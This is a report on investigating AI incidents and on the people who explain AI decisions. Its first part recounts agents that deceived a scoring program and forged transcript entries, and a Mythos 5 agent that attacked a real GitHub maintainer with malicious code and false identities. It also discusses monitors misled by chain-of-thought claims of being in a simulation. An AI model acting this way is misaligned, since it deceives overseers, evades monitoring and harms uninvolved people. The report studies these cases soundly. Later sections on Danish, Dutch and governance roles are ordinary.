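Agents had also falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more skilful forgeries. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, yet METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. They could both be right if the monitors use different logs or if OpenAI had not observed the same attempts, but a court or regulator would want to know which explanation is correct.

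### Using a participant to analyse the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so three people could not read them in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. These agents used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then checked selected passages themselves.

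The analysis agents' work was often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive act against Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. METR had another agent review the case, which said that its predecessor might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the act.

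METR found no instance of Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check, because models from different developers are less likely to share biases. OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts, but METR could have asked to do this with a small sample.

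These weaknesses affect some of METR's findings more than others. A person can verify a quoted message or confirm that agents had the flags before the attack began. The share of agents that joined depends on how an AI model classified thousands of pages, and descriptions of the agents' attitudes depend on that classification even more.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics have good grounds to argue that these terms prevented METR from being fully independent. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, supplied the evidence and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on the draft and limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR had to take OpenAI's word on several points, including that nothing important had happened between 26 June and 6 July beyond what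 OpenAI showed it. OpenAI also contributed one of the seven questions, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, and would look better if the answer was yes.

METR answers that it took no payment apart from the computing credits, that OpenAI supplied more data when asked, and that it disclosed in the report anything else OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions. It also admits in a footnote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

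That answer is fairly convincing about the accuracy of what METR published, because an inquiry under OpenAI's control would hardly have contradicted OpenAI on the motive or reported false entries in its transcripts. The answer is much less convincing about what METR did not investigate, because OpenAI had to agree to every question. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effective its response to the June alert was. By contrast, the safety board that investigated the Uber crash did not need Uber's permission to examine how the company supervised its drivers.

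### Mythos 5 and the software project

The British test took place between 25 and 28 July at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities.

According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), one Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that an unrelated project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, belonged to the network it had to enter. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the agent ran out of time.

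AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of staff raising the alarm. It then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one unauthorised action. The five other models had none in 44 runs.

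AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. One of those choices was to give the agent internet access, without which it could not have reached the maintainer. But all seven models went through the same exercise and most took no unauthorised action, so the conditions alone do not explain what Mythos 5 did.

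### Rerunning the model from one point

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had acted this way. Anthropic's analysis relied on replay, in which the investigator cuts a transcript off just before the act and lets the model continue from there many times to see how often it does the same thing.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one such point. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of reruns under similar conditions.

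Neither Kumari nor Infobae gives the number of reruns or a margin of error. If there were only 30 for each model, 83% would mean 25 attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be from 65% to 94%. For a model that attacked in 4 of 30 reruns, the range would be about 4% to 31%. Because these ranges do not overlap, even 30 reruns per model would be enough to show a difference between the models, but too few to give precise rates.

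The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. If one run in 43 gets there, the chance that a new run would include this attack is 83% of 1/43, or about 2%. An investigator needs both numbers to judge how dangerous the model is in ordinary use, but mainly the 83% to explain this particular attack.

The comparison with the other models has a weakness, because they had to continue a transcript Mythos 5 had written. A model might be less likely to follow a plan it would not have produced itself. A fairer test would also start each model from the beginning, though it would take many more runs to produce enough attacks to compare.

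### Warnings before and during the attack

Replay also let Anthropic change one part of the transcript and keep the rest. Researchers edited the model's notes to include a clear warning that its actions could harm real people. When this warning came before the attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 13% of reruns, down from 83%, Infobae reports. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns. Adding explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

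Put on the same scale, the results are:

| Starting point of the rerun | Held back or stopped, no warning | Held back or stopped, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 17% | 87% |
| During the attack | 2% | 5% |

Anthropic calls this effect "momentum". It says the model's notes on its own progress led it to treat its course as sound, so later signs of harm had little effect. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The two warnings were worded differently, and a transcript from the middle of an attack contains more of everything, not only progress notes. Anthropic could test its explanation by deleting only the notes and checking whether the model stopped more often. The rise from 2% to 5% may also be due to chance, since with 100 reruns in each condition it would be a difference of only three runs.

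AISI's results are harder to reconcile with the large effect of the early warning. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model attacked just as often when AISI told it plainly that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The source of the warning may explain the difference, since Anthropic put it in the model's own notes. AISI's warning may also have come later in the run. Until someone tries the same warning in several places, Anthropic's result is not proof that telling an agent the truth early enough will stop it.

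### What replay leaves open about training

Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the other models, so some of the cause must lie in the model and not only in the situation. Replay cannot show how that cause arose. Mythos 5 differs from the other models in its training data, its rewards and probably much else, any of which could be responsible.

Anthropic could also run the same replay on copies of Mythos 5 saved at different stages of training. If the attack rate jumped after one stage, researchers would know which stage to examine and could then train a copy without the suspected rewards. Kumari reports that Anthropic is examining how training can help models to recognise harm and change course, but that work could find a remedy without identifying the cause.

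The Hugging Face case has the opposite gap, because OpenAI published training trends for its main model but no replays of it. Each company therefore has a kind of evidence that the other's account lacks, and outsiders have seen neither kind in full.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the same tendency as Mythos 5. In September AISI reported that it made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. More than one company therefore seems to be using training that produces this behaviour.

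### How far to believe a chain of thought

Both investigations relied on chains of thought for the agents' reasons. A chain of thought can be detailed and sound sincere but still leave out what mattered.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. METR replied the same year, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but that its chain of thought reveals much more when a task requires long reasoning. An attack that takes many steps resembles such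 a task more than it resembles a multiple-choice question.

The 2026 incidents add a different problem, because the reason a model states may not be what drives its behaviour. In one incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic writes that the model repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the truth more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. If believing it was in a simulation had been the real reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made more difference.

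The GitHub transcript is similarly inconsistent. iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent judged it "more likely" that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. In August, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage quoted by Willison. AISI's October analysis found that the model hardly ever considered possible harm unprompted, but often acknowledged it when asked, and then carried on. An investigator who read only the original chain of thought might have concluded that the model could not see the harm.

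AISI also warns that this kind of mistaken reasoning makes models harder to monitor, according to Punto Informatico. A monitoring program that reads "this is only a simulation" in a model's reasoning may let a harmful action pass.

The chains of thought from the Hugging Face attack seem more trustworthy, at least about the agents' immediate plans. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scoring program. They expected it to read their transcripts, but METR saw no sign that they were interested in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents have had less opportunity to learn to make their reasoning look innocent. Their conduct also supports what they wrote, since they held flags they could have submitted but did not. But nobody has been able to remove a stated reason and rerun the main model, which is the test that cast doubt on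 Mythos 5's claims about simulations.

### Questions to ask after an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the 2025 paper that examined the Copilot flaw, sorts causes into factors in the system, factors in its context and errors by the agent. Applied to the two attacks, its framework gives this picture:

| Kind of factor | Hugging Face | The GitHub project |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that reinforced improvised cooperation and shortcuts | A tendency much stronger in Mythos 5 than in three other models, of unknown origin |
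| Context | Impossible tasks, sparse instructions, messages from other agents | Internet access, safety filters switched off |
| Error in reasoning | Belief that the scoring program would read transcripts | Belief that a stranger's project belonged to the test |

The framework is good at revealing contributing factors that a company might overlook, such as the mistaken belief about scoring. Under the framework, developers would keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and make them available to investigators. But it fits less well when an agent understands the situation and acts anyway. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Their decision came from the model's dispositions, not from a misunderstanding.

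METR published a list of questions about such dispositions on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match questions on that list. The agreement left out three other questions on the list: whether the behaviour belongs to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

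Investigators of the GitHub case made more progress on these questions. By August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests to look for a pattern, iTnews reports. The edited replays show how Mythos 5 behaves when circumstances change, but they tested only whether it would stop, not whether it would do something worse. How the behavior arose in training remains unexplained.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the Python package incident, so outsiders can study one of the model's attacks. But the transcript records only a single run and contains nothing about the model's training.

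## Explainers at work: a Danish agency and a Dutch police force

Most people who explain AI systems at work answer colleagues' questions rather than investigate attacks. A colleague wants to know why a model has flagged a company or a street, and has to decide what to do about it. Researchers have studied how staff handle such questions at the Danish Business Authority and in the Dutch police. Both had people doing much the same work as the jobs forecast in 2017, though under different titles.

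### What the Danish models decide

The Danish Business Authority runs a register of about 809,000 companies and enforces the laws on their registration and accounts. It has around 700 employees, and in 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab to reduce their manual work. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) lists eight of the lab's projects. One model predicts which companies are heading for insolvency, another helps staff check passports, and others look for mistakes in accounts. None of them makes a final decision that affects a citizen or a company.

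Data scientists at the lab have to explain the models to the agency's case workers, who need to know what looks suspicious about a new company. The case workers then have to explain decisions to the people who run the companies. For example, a founder whose application has stalled needs a reason she can act on or dispute.

Asatiani and colleagues propose a framework with six dimensions, each a place to look for an explanation:

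| Dimension | Where the explanation lies | An example from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How the model turns inputs into outputs | Choosing a model that indicates which factors mattered |
| Goals | What the developers counted as success | Agreeing with case workers which measure of accuracy to use |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Having specialists label the examples |
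| Input data | The quality of what goes into the model | Rotating photographs of identity documents before processing them |
| Output data | Whether people can verify the result | Having case workers check doubtful documents |
| Environment | The conditions the model was built for | Blocking images that do not show documents |

Only the first is about how the model gets from input to output. The others can still explain a good deal, since a model trained only on small companies may well misjudge a large one. But several of the agency's measures are controls that explain nothing. For example, rotating a photograph prevents an error but doesn't show why the model would have made it.

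### Finding sham companies

One of the lab's models estimates the probability that someone has set up a new company for fraud. Case workers cannot spot such companies at a glance, so the lab wanted a model that would show the reasons for its estimates. It chose gradient boosting, which had performed best in a comparison, and rejected a neural network as too complex to explain.

Asatiani and colleagues call the chosen model explainable, but it is not interpretable in the way a scorecard is. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a person can follow one tree but not hundreds together. One of the data scientists said such algorithms can give case workers "some sense" of which factors are most important. This is a post-hoc explanation, which, like others of its kind, may be wrong.

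Case workers can also change the probability at which the model flags a company. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new companies are shams. At a high threshold, the model might flag 20 companies, 12 of them shams. At a lower one, it might flag 100, 18 of them shams. Case workers would then catch six more shams but would have to check 82 honest companies instead of eight. The right choice depends on how much time they have, which they know better than the data scientists do. A team leader at the lab thought that being able to adjust or mute a model had made case workers much more willing to accept it.

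Fraudsters change their methods, so the agency's models go out of date. One case worker recalled that many bakeries once committed fraud, but said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries. A model that kept learning from new cases could adapt, but it might then treat the same company differently from one week to the next. The agency instead retrains its models in batches, accepting that they fall behind between batches, because changes in their behaviour are then easier to trace.

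### One model from training to use

The agency did allow a neural network to check whether founders had signed the documents needed to set up a company. Specialists labelled scanned documents, and the lab set some aside for testing. For each document, the finished model gives the probabilities of a handwritten signature, a digital signature and no signature.

A steering committee decides which of the lab's prototypes should go into use, and an outside vendor then builds the working versions. One of the vendor's testers gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, which it classified as a signed document. The agency responded by adding a filter that first checks whether an image shows a document, a fix that didn't require finding out why the model had misclassified the toy.

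Case workers look at every document that the model classifies as incomplete or cannot classify with confidence. If a founder phones to ask why the agency rejected her document, the case worker can say, "I have looked at the document. It isn't signed." The data scientist who gave this example added that nobody has to tell the founder about "a variable 644 in the corner". The case worker is giving the reason for his own decision rather than explaining the model, which is enough because anyone can see whether a page is signed.

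These checks protect founders from wrongful rejection, but they do less to catch a document that the model wrongly and confidently accepts. That document goes on to the next stage, where a colleague may notice the mistake.

### Limits in place of an explanation

Asatiani and colleagues use this case to derive three conditions for using a black box. Its opacity must add very little risk to people's wellbeing, the law must not require an explanation of how it works, and the organisation must be able to keep its effects internal and have people control its output. The signature model meets all three conditions. A black box that refused people credit would fail the second in both Europe and the United States. The agency's insolvency model would fail the third if it were a black box, because consultants outside the agency use it to advise struggling companies.

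The agency also gives each model one narrow task, which limits the damage a fault can do and makes the fault easier to find. But paying people to do the checking costs money. Asatiani and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the efficiency gains have outweighed this cost.

The researchers' evidence comes mostly from interviews with the agency's staff between August 2018 and January 2020. They spoke to the lab's data scientists and a few case workers but not to founders. One of the researchers had worked at the agency, and they chose it as an example of good practice. The study shows that staff found these limits workable, but it contains no error rates, so it cannot show how many bad documents or sham companies got through.

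### A map of future burglaries

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, studied what happened when Dutch police tried to explain crime forecasts, which nobody can check at a glance. Lauren Waardenburg spent 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, with the police in a large Dutch city. Her dissertation on this fieldwork, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), reports that she observed the intelligence department for 565 hours, conducted 33 formal interviews and did some of the department's work herself. The system was already in use when she arrived, so she relied partly on staff's memories for the earliest period.

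The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System, which divides the country into small squares and predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are likely. It uses 47 facts about each square, 19 about the population and 28 about past crime. The results appear on a map, with darker colours for higher risk.

Police managers decided where to send patrols but did not want to use the map of predicted crime themselves. The data scientists worked in another building and rarely spoke to the managers. After a trial in five cities, evaluators from the police academy suggested that intelligence officers could connect the two groups. These officers had been back-office staff who searched databases for their colleagues. Their new task was to find out why the system predicted a crime, although the data scientists thought the officers needed only the maps.

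### From passing on predictions to replacing them

Waardenburg describes how the intelligence officers became first messengers, then interpreters, then curators. As messengers, they copied the predictions into a weekly list by choosing an option in a drop-down menu 168 times. The list covered about 28 periods and up to 56 places, with no reasons for any of them. Managers found it too long to use.

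The officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for the predictions, but received only general explanations and a list of variables. So they looked for reasons in police files and asked patrol officers about the neighbourhoods. They cut the weekly list to five periods and two places, and added details such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, or the names of possible suspects. They also deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. This made the list more believable, but it would have removed any correct warning about a place where burglaries had not yet started.

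Managers liked the new version and began inviting the officers to their meetings. Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award. In internal messages, the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm.

By the end, the officers were choosing the problems themselves. They had asked their local IT desk for an Excel tool that organised reports of past crimes and made no predictions. One officer, whom Waardenburg calls Wendy, said they would identify a problem first and then see whether the Crime Anticipation System supported their judgement. The officers gave managers a single slide with a short recommendation and no source. The head of the intelligence department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from management. Managers usually followed the advice without knowing that it no longer came from the algorithm.

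### Why the officers could not see the reasons

The data scientists told the officers that the system did not easily show why it had predicted something, and claimed that its mathematics "probably extends beyond human reasoning". Waardenburg largely accepts this and describes the barrier as impassable. But she also reports that the system used logistic regression, the technique behind ordinary credit scorecards. It calculates the probability p of a crime in a square from a weighted sum:

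ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here x₁ to x₄₇ are the facts about the square and b₀ to b₄₇ are numbers learned from past crimes. A data scientist can see how much each fact adds to the sum. Suppose the sum is −4 for an average square, which means a probability of about 2%, and −2 for a square marked red, which means about 12%. If recent burglaries account for 1.4 of the difference, house prices for 0.4 and the residents' ages for 0.2, recent burglaries are the main reason the square is red.

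Knowing what a prediction was based on would have helped the officers. One officer, Fred, said that if a prediction came from past crimes, he could suggest patrols, but if it came from signs of wealth, the police should warn residents to protect their homes. Another said that even the top three reasons would help.

Such a list would not show why burglars chose the street. When two facts tend to go together, the model can divide the credit between them arbitrarily, and, as with SHAP, the answer depends on the baseline. Still, the officers' main obstacle seems to have been a lack of access and cooperation, which an organisation can correct. They would have had a much harder problem with a deep neural network.

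### A human judgement that passes for the machine's

The Danish case worker and the Dutch intelligence officers both replaced the model's reasons with their own. The case worker said openly that he had looked at the document, which the founder could also look at. But the police managers thought the advice came from the system, and they could not easily check it.

A plausible story is easy to produce in these conditions. The retailer's staff made up stories about an algorithm they could follow, and the Dutch officers had even less to constrain their explanations. An officer who saw a red square and knew that the houses there had old locks could give the locks as the reason. The system had no data on locks, so it could not have used them to mark the square, though old locks might explain the earlier burglaries that it did count.

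The substitution also undid one of the developers' precautions. They had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but the officers added suspects' names, and one described adding a photograph. A resident who asked why the police were watching him might have heard, correctly, that the algorithm used no personal data, even though the advice that sent the patrol did.

It also became impossible to judge the algorithm by its results. A manager who saw burglaries fall might have bought more prediction software, but if the advice helped at all, it may have been because people read crime reports. The 47% fall is weak evidence for either the software or the people, because the station won the award for having the largest fall, and among many stations some will have a very good year by chance. Burglars may also have moved on to other crimes.

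### When local knowledge is better

In the officers' defence, they sometimes knew better than the system. They noticed that it predicted thefts from cars in an area where they believed cars were not allowed, though a data scientist replied that it was a parking area. They had a stronger case about why the system predicted so many burglaries for the morning. Victims who come home to a burgled house can often say only that it happened between, for example, 8 am and 6 pm. The officers inferred from the police files that the system counted such burglaries at the start of the period, which would explain the morning predictions.

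The way analysts count burglary times could change when police patrol. Suppose two burglaries happened at unknown times between 8 am and 6 pm, and a third between 4 pm and 6 pm. If an analyst counts only starting times, the morning looks more dangerous, with two burglaries at 8 am and one at 4 pm. If the analyst spreads each burglary evenly over its period, each hour before 4 pm gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 burglaries and each of the last two hours gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7, so patrols should go out in the late afternoon. The officers' Excel tool used a weighted average of the periods, and they found its times easier to explain. The data scientists defended their own method as the only scientifically proven one.

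In *Predictive policing ontcijferd* (2020), Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman go further and argue that predictive policing depends on the knowledge of many people, from data scientists to officers on the street. On that view, it is a mistake to expect an untouched prediction to be useful. But local knowledge can also be wrong, and the officers drew much of theirs from police reports. In another part of her dissertation, Waardenburg found that some patrol officers avoided certain street work because of the reporting it would involve. Any crimes missing from the reports for this reason would also be missing from both the algorithm and the Excel tool.

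Waardenburg reports no randomized trial of whether the officers improved on the system. To run one, the police could have saved both sets of recommendations before each week began. A fair comparison would match the officers' two places with the system's top two, not with its full list of 56. Counting the crimes that followed could still mislead, because a patrol that prevents a burglary makes a correct prediction look false. The police would therefore have to choose at random which areas followed the officers' advice and which followed the system's, then compare crime across many weeks.

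Even if the officers did better in that comparison, their explanations of why the system produced its output could still be false. Checking them requires the counterfactual test: if an officer says a square is red because of recent burglaries, a data scientist can remove those burglaries from the input and see whether the colour fades. The police could then keep the officers' advice and present it as the officers' own.

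### Explaining as the work of a whole organisation

The Dutch police left explanation to a small department without access to the model. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) and the consultancy AlixPartners instead treat it as a capability that a whole company has to build. Wixom, Someh and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation*, divide it into four practices, which Someh, Beath and Zutavern, in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Explanation Capability*, later present as its four dimensions:

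- Decision tracing means showing how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs, for example with LIME.
- Bias remediation means finding and correcting unfairness and other errors that a model has learned from its data.
- Boundary setting means deciding where people can rely on a model's results and where they should use their own judgement.
- Value formulation means showing the people involved that the benefits of a model justify its costs and risks.

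One of their company examples is the Spanish bank BBVA, whose app sorts customers' payments into categories such as rent and food. Wixom and colleagues present the app as a promising use of AI and do not describe how the bank explained it, but their framework is easy to apply to it. Decision tracing would show which words in a payment's description led the app to label the payment as rent. To look for bias, the bank could check whether the app makes more mistakes for customers who leave the description blank. It could set a boundary by keeping the labels out of loan decisions, and judge the app's value by whether customers use it to plan their spending. Customers can also spot many errors because they know what they bought.

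The framework assigns work to AI experts, data engineers, designers, system owners and "translators". In the Dutch case, it would have required data scientists to share responsibility for tracing predictions, which the intelligence officers could not do alone. The evidence for the framework is thin, however. The researchers asked executives at large companies to name the three main obstacles to adopting AI, and 53 replied. They added accounts of projects by teams at AlixPartners, which helps to fund the centre, as BBVA did. This evidence does not show that companies with all four practices explain their systems better.

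There is also a problem with how Wixom and colleagues define explanation, as the ability to build confidence that AI will do the right thing. The Dutch intelligence officers built a great deal of confidence, and managers sent out patrols because of it, but much of that confidence was in a system the officers had stopped relying on. A stricter test would be whether a data scientist could trace one of the officers' slides back to the prediction behind it.

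## Who is employed to explain and investigate AI decisions today

The Danish case workers and the Dutch intelligence officers explained AI as part of their existing jobs, and surveys suggest that many companies arrange the work the same way. Daugherty and Wilson had expected more separate positions. *How artificial intelligence is reimagining work* (Eastwood, 2018) describes an MIT class in which they predicted that companies would need a chief AI officer, a data compliance officer and an algorithm forensic analyst. The analyst would explain data models to people inside and outside the company, a milder task than the autopsies described in the 2017 article.

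The two later discussed their forecast in MIT Sloan Management Review's recorded conversation *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*. A reader, Gopi Gopalakrishnan, asked in the comments how an explainer could do the job if even a system's developers could not fully understand its decisions. Many of the jobs companies have since created avoid this problem because they involve checking, limiting or documenting AI systems and seldom require explaining a particular decision.

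### What the job figures count

The most detailed survey is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, and Credo AI, which sells governance software. "AI governance" covers the rules a company sets for its AI, the checks it makes and the people in charge of both. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered the survey in spring 2024, and 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance. Half of the professionals doing this work typically belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Only 8% of respondents listed setting up an AI governance team among their organisation's top AI priorities.

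A larger survey, with more than 1,600 respondents, followed in March and April 2025 for IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, the first in the series to include the pay of AI governance staff. According to a summary by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance. ISACA, another professional association, found that the median privacy team among its respondents had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. The two associations surveyed different people, but together their figures suggest that many companies have added AI to the duties of a small, already busy team.

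Advertisements also show some new posts. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) describes 2025 as the year AI governance became noticeable in the job market. GSDC's *AI Risk Compliance Jobs Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,217 advertised roles whose descriptions mention AI governance, model risk, responsible AI or AI compliance. GSDC sells certificates and claims that 68% of the postings explicitly request one of them, which is hard to believe and makes its count less trustworthy. According to Axial Search figures cited by Tech Jack Solutions, 51% of AI governance postings are in consulting and other professional services, and 72% are at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Large consultancies, like the one that made the forecast, now seem to do much of the hiring.

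The prediction that companies would appoint chief AI officers has held up well. Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Analytics Officers Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) found that nearly half of organisations had added AI leadership roles, though an executive-search firm has an interest in that trend. None of these figures includes a count of algorithm forensics analysts, transparency analysts or explainability strategists, so they don't show whether companies use those titles. They also don't show how many people in AI governance ever explain a decision, because the field includes people who write company policies on chatbots.

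### Eight roles compared

The work itself is easier to find than the titles. The table describes the usual position, which varies with the employer.

| Role | What the person explains | To whom | Access | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model validator at a bank | Whether a model works as expected, and where it fails | The bank's managers | Code and data for the bank's own models, often less for bought ones | Can press for changes or limits |
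| AI governance or risk officer | Which uses the company allows, and on what conditions | Executives, staff, regulators | Mostly documents and risk assessments | Whatever the company grants |
| Internal auditor | Whether others carried out their checks properly | The board | Company records | None directly |
| External auditor | Whether a system or company meets a standard | The client, sometimes a regulator | Set by contract or law | None, but can refuse a clean report |
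| Overseer under the EU AI Act | What an output means in the case at hand | Colleagues, sometimes the person affected | Outputs and the maker's instructions | Can disregard an output or halt the system |
| Incident responder | What happened and how to contain it | The company's leaders, other victims | Live systems and logs | Can usually take systems offline |
| Interpretability researcher at a laboratory | What inside a model produces a behaviour | The model's developers | Weights, internal activity, often training data | None; advises |
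| Outside investigator | What an AI system did and why | The company, often the public | Whatever the company allows | None, but may be able to publish |

The people with the best access to a model's workings have little formal power over its use. The overseer can halt a system but may know only what its maker has written in the manual. The incident responder has both access and power but little time. At OpenAI, the staff who traced the 27 June alert advised that the test did not need to stop.

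### The bank's model validator

Model validators at banks come closest to an established profession of people who explain AI decisions. American regulators issued their main guidance on model validation in 2011, six years before the Accenture article described such skills as unprecedented.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced its predecessor on 17 April 2026, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence from the developers to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings.

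Validation has three parts. The validator first examines the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the guidance suggests that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical. The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. After that, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case its customers or products change.

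Suppose, with invented figures, that a credit model predicted 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and 70 defaulted. The validator splits the borrowers into groups:

| Borrowers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 800 | 32 | 33 |
| New customers | 200 | 8 | 37 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 70 |

A validator at a bank might find that a lending model works for existing customers but fails badly for new ones. If the training data contained hardly any new customers, that is probably the cause, and the obvious precaution is to stop using the model for new customers until the developers have retrained it. This finding explains a pattern of errors, but not why the model approved any particular borrower.

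Validators have more trouble with models that the bank buys, because the seller may keep the code, data or method secret, but the guidance still treats validation of these models as important. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before it is validated, provided the bank takes more care over the model's limits. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, though the OCC says the agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of these systems.

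Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models, but they cannot enforce the guidance itself. Now that supervisors no longer insist on validators, the 2017 argument can be tested. Banks will keep their validators if executives want their models explained, but can be expected to cut them if they were there mainly to satisfy supervisors. It is too early to know which will happen.

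### Posts that law creates

The EU's AI Act goes further by giving particular people duties and powers. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one that scores credit applicants, must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's maker must build it so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

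The Act does not require a new job, so a bank can give the duty to an experienced loan officer. A law also cannot guarantee that this officer will notice a mistake, just as Uber's policies did not keep its test driver watching the road.

Article 73 comes closer to requiring a forensics analyst. When a high-risk system on the EU market is involved in a serious incident, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, and shorter after a death. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the causes.

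Someone at the company therefore has to judge causes within days and preserve the evidence. But the company investigates itself, and Article 73 would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never put that model on the market. Like Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in the same chapter, Article 73 may or may not already apply while the rules for high-risk systems are on hold.

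American states have focused on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers another California measure, SB 813, on independent organisations that would verify AI systems. Such laws would create steady work for people who check systems against a standard.

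Posts that exist only because executives wanted them are harder to find. In the IAPP's survey, 30% of organisations that did not yet use AI were already working on its governance. Their executives may have been cautious about technology they did not understand or preparing for the AI Act, but the survey does not show which. Interpretability researchers are the clearest example of staff whom companies want for their own reasons, since developers can use the researchers' findings to correct and improve models. That demand comes from the engineers who build AI systems, whereas the forecast was about the executives who buy them.

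### Outsiders inside the laboratories

The incidents of 2026 led to a new job, the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company for months. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. No law required this, but both companies were under heavy political pressure, so wanting to understand their own systems is unlikely to have been the executives' only motive.

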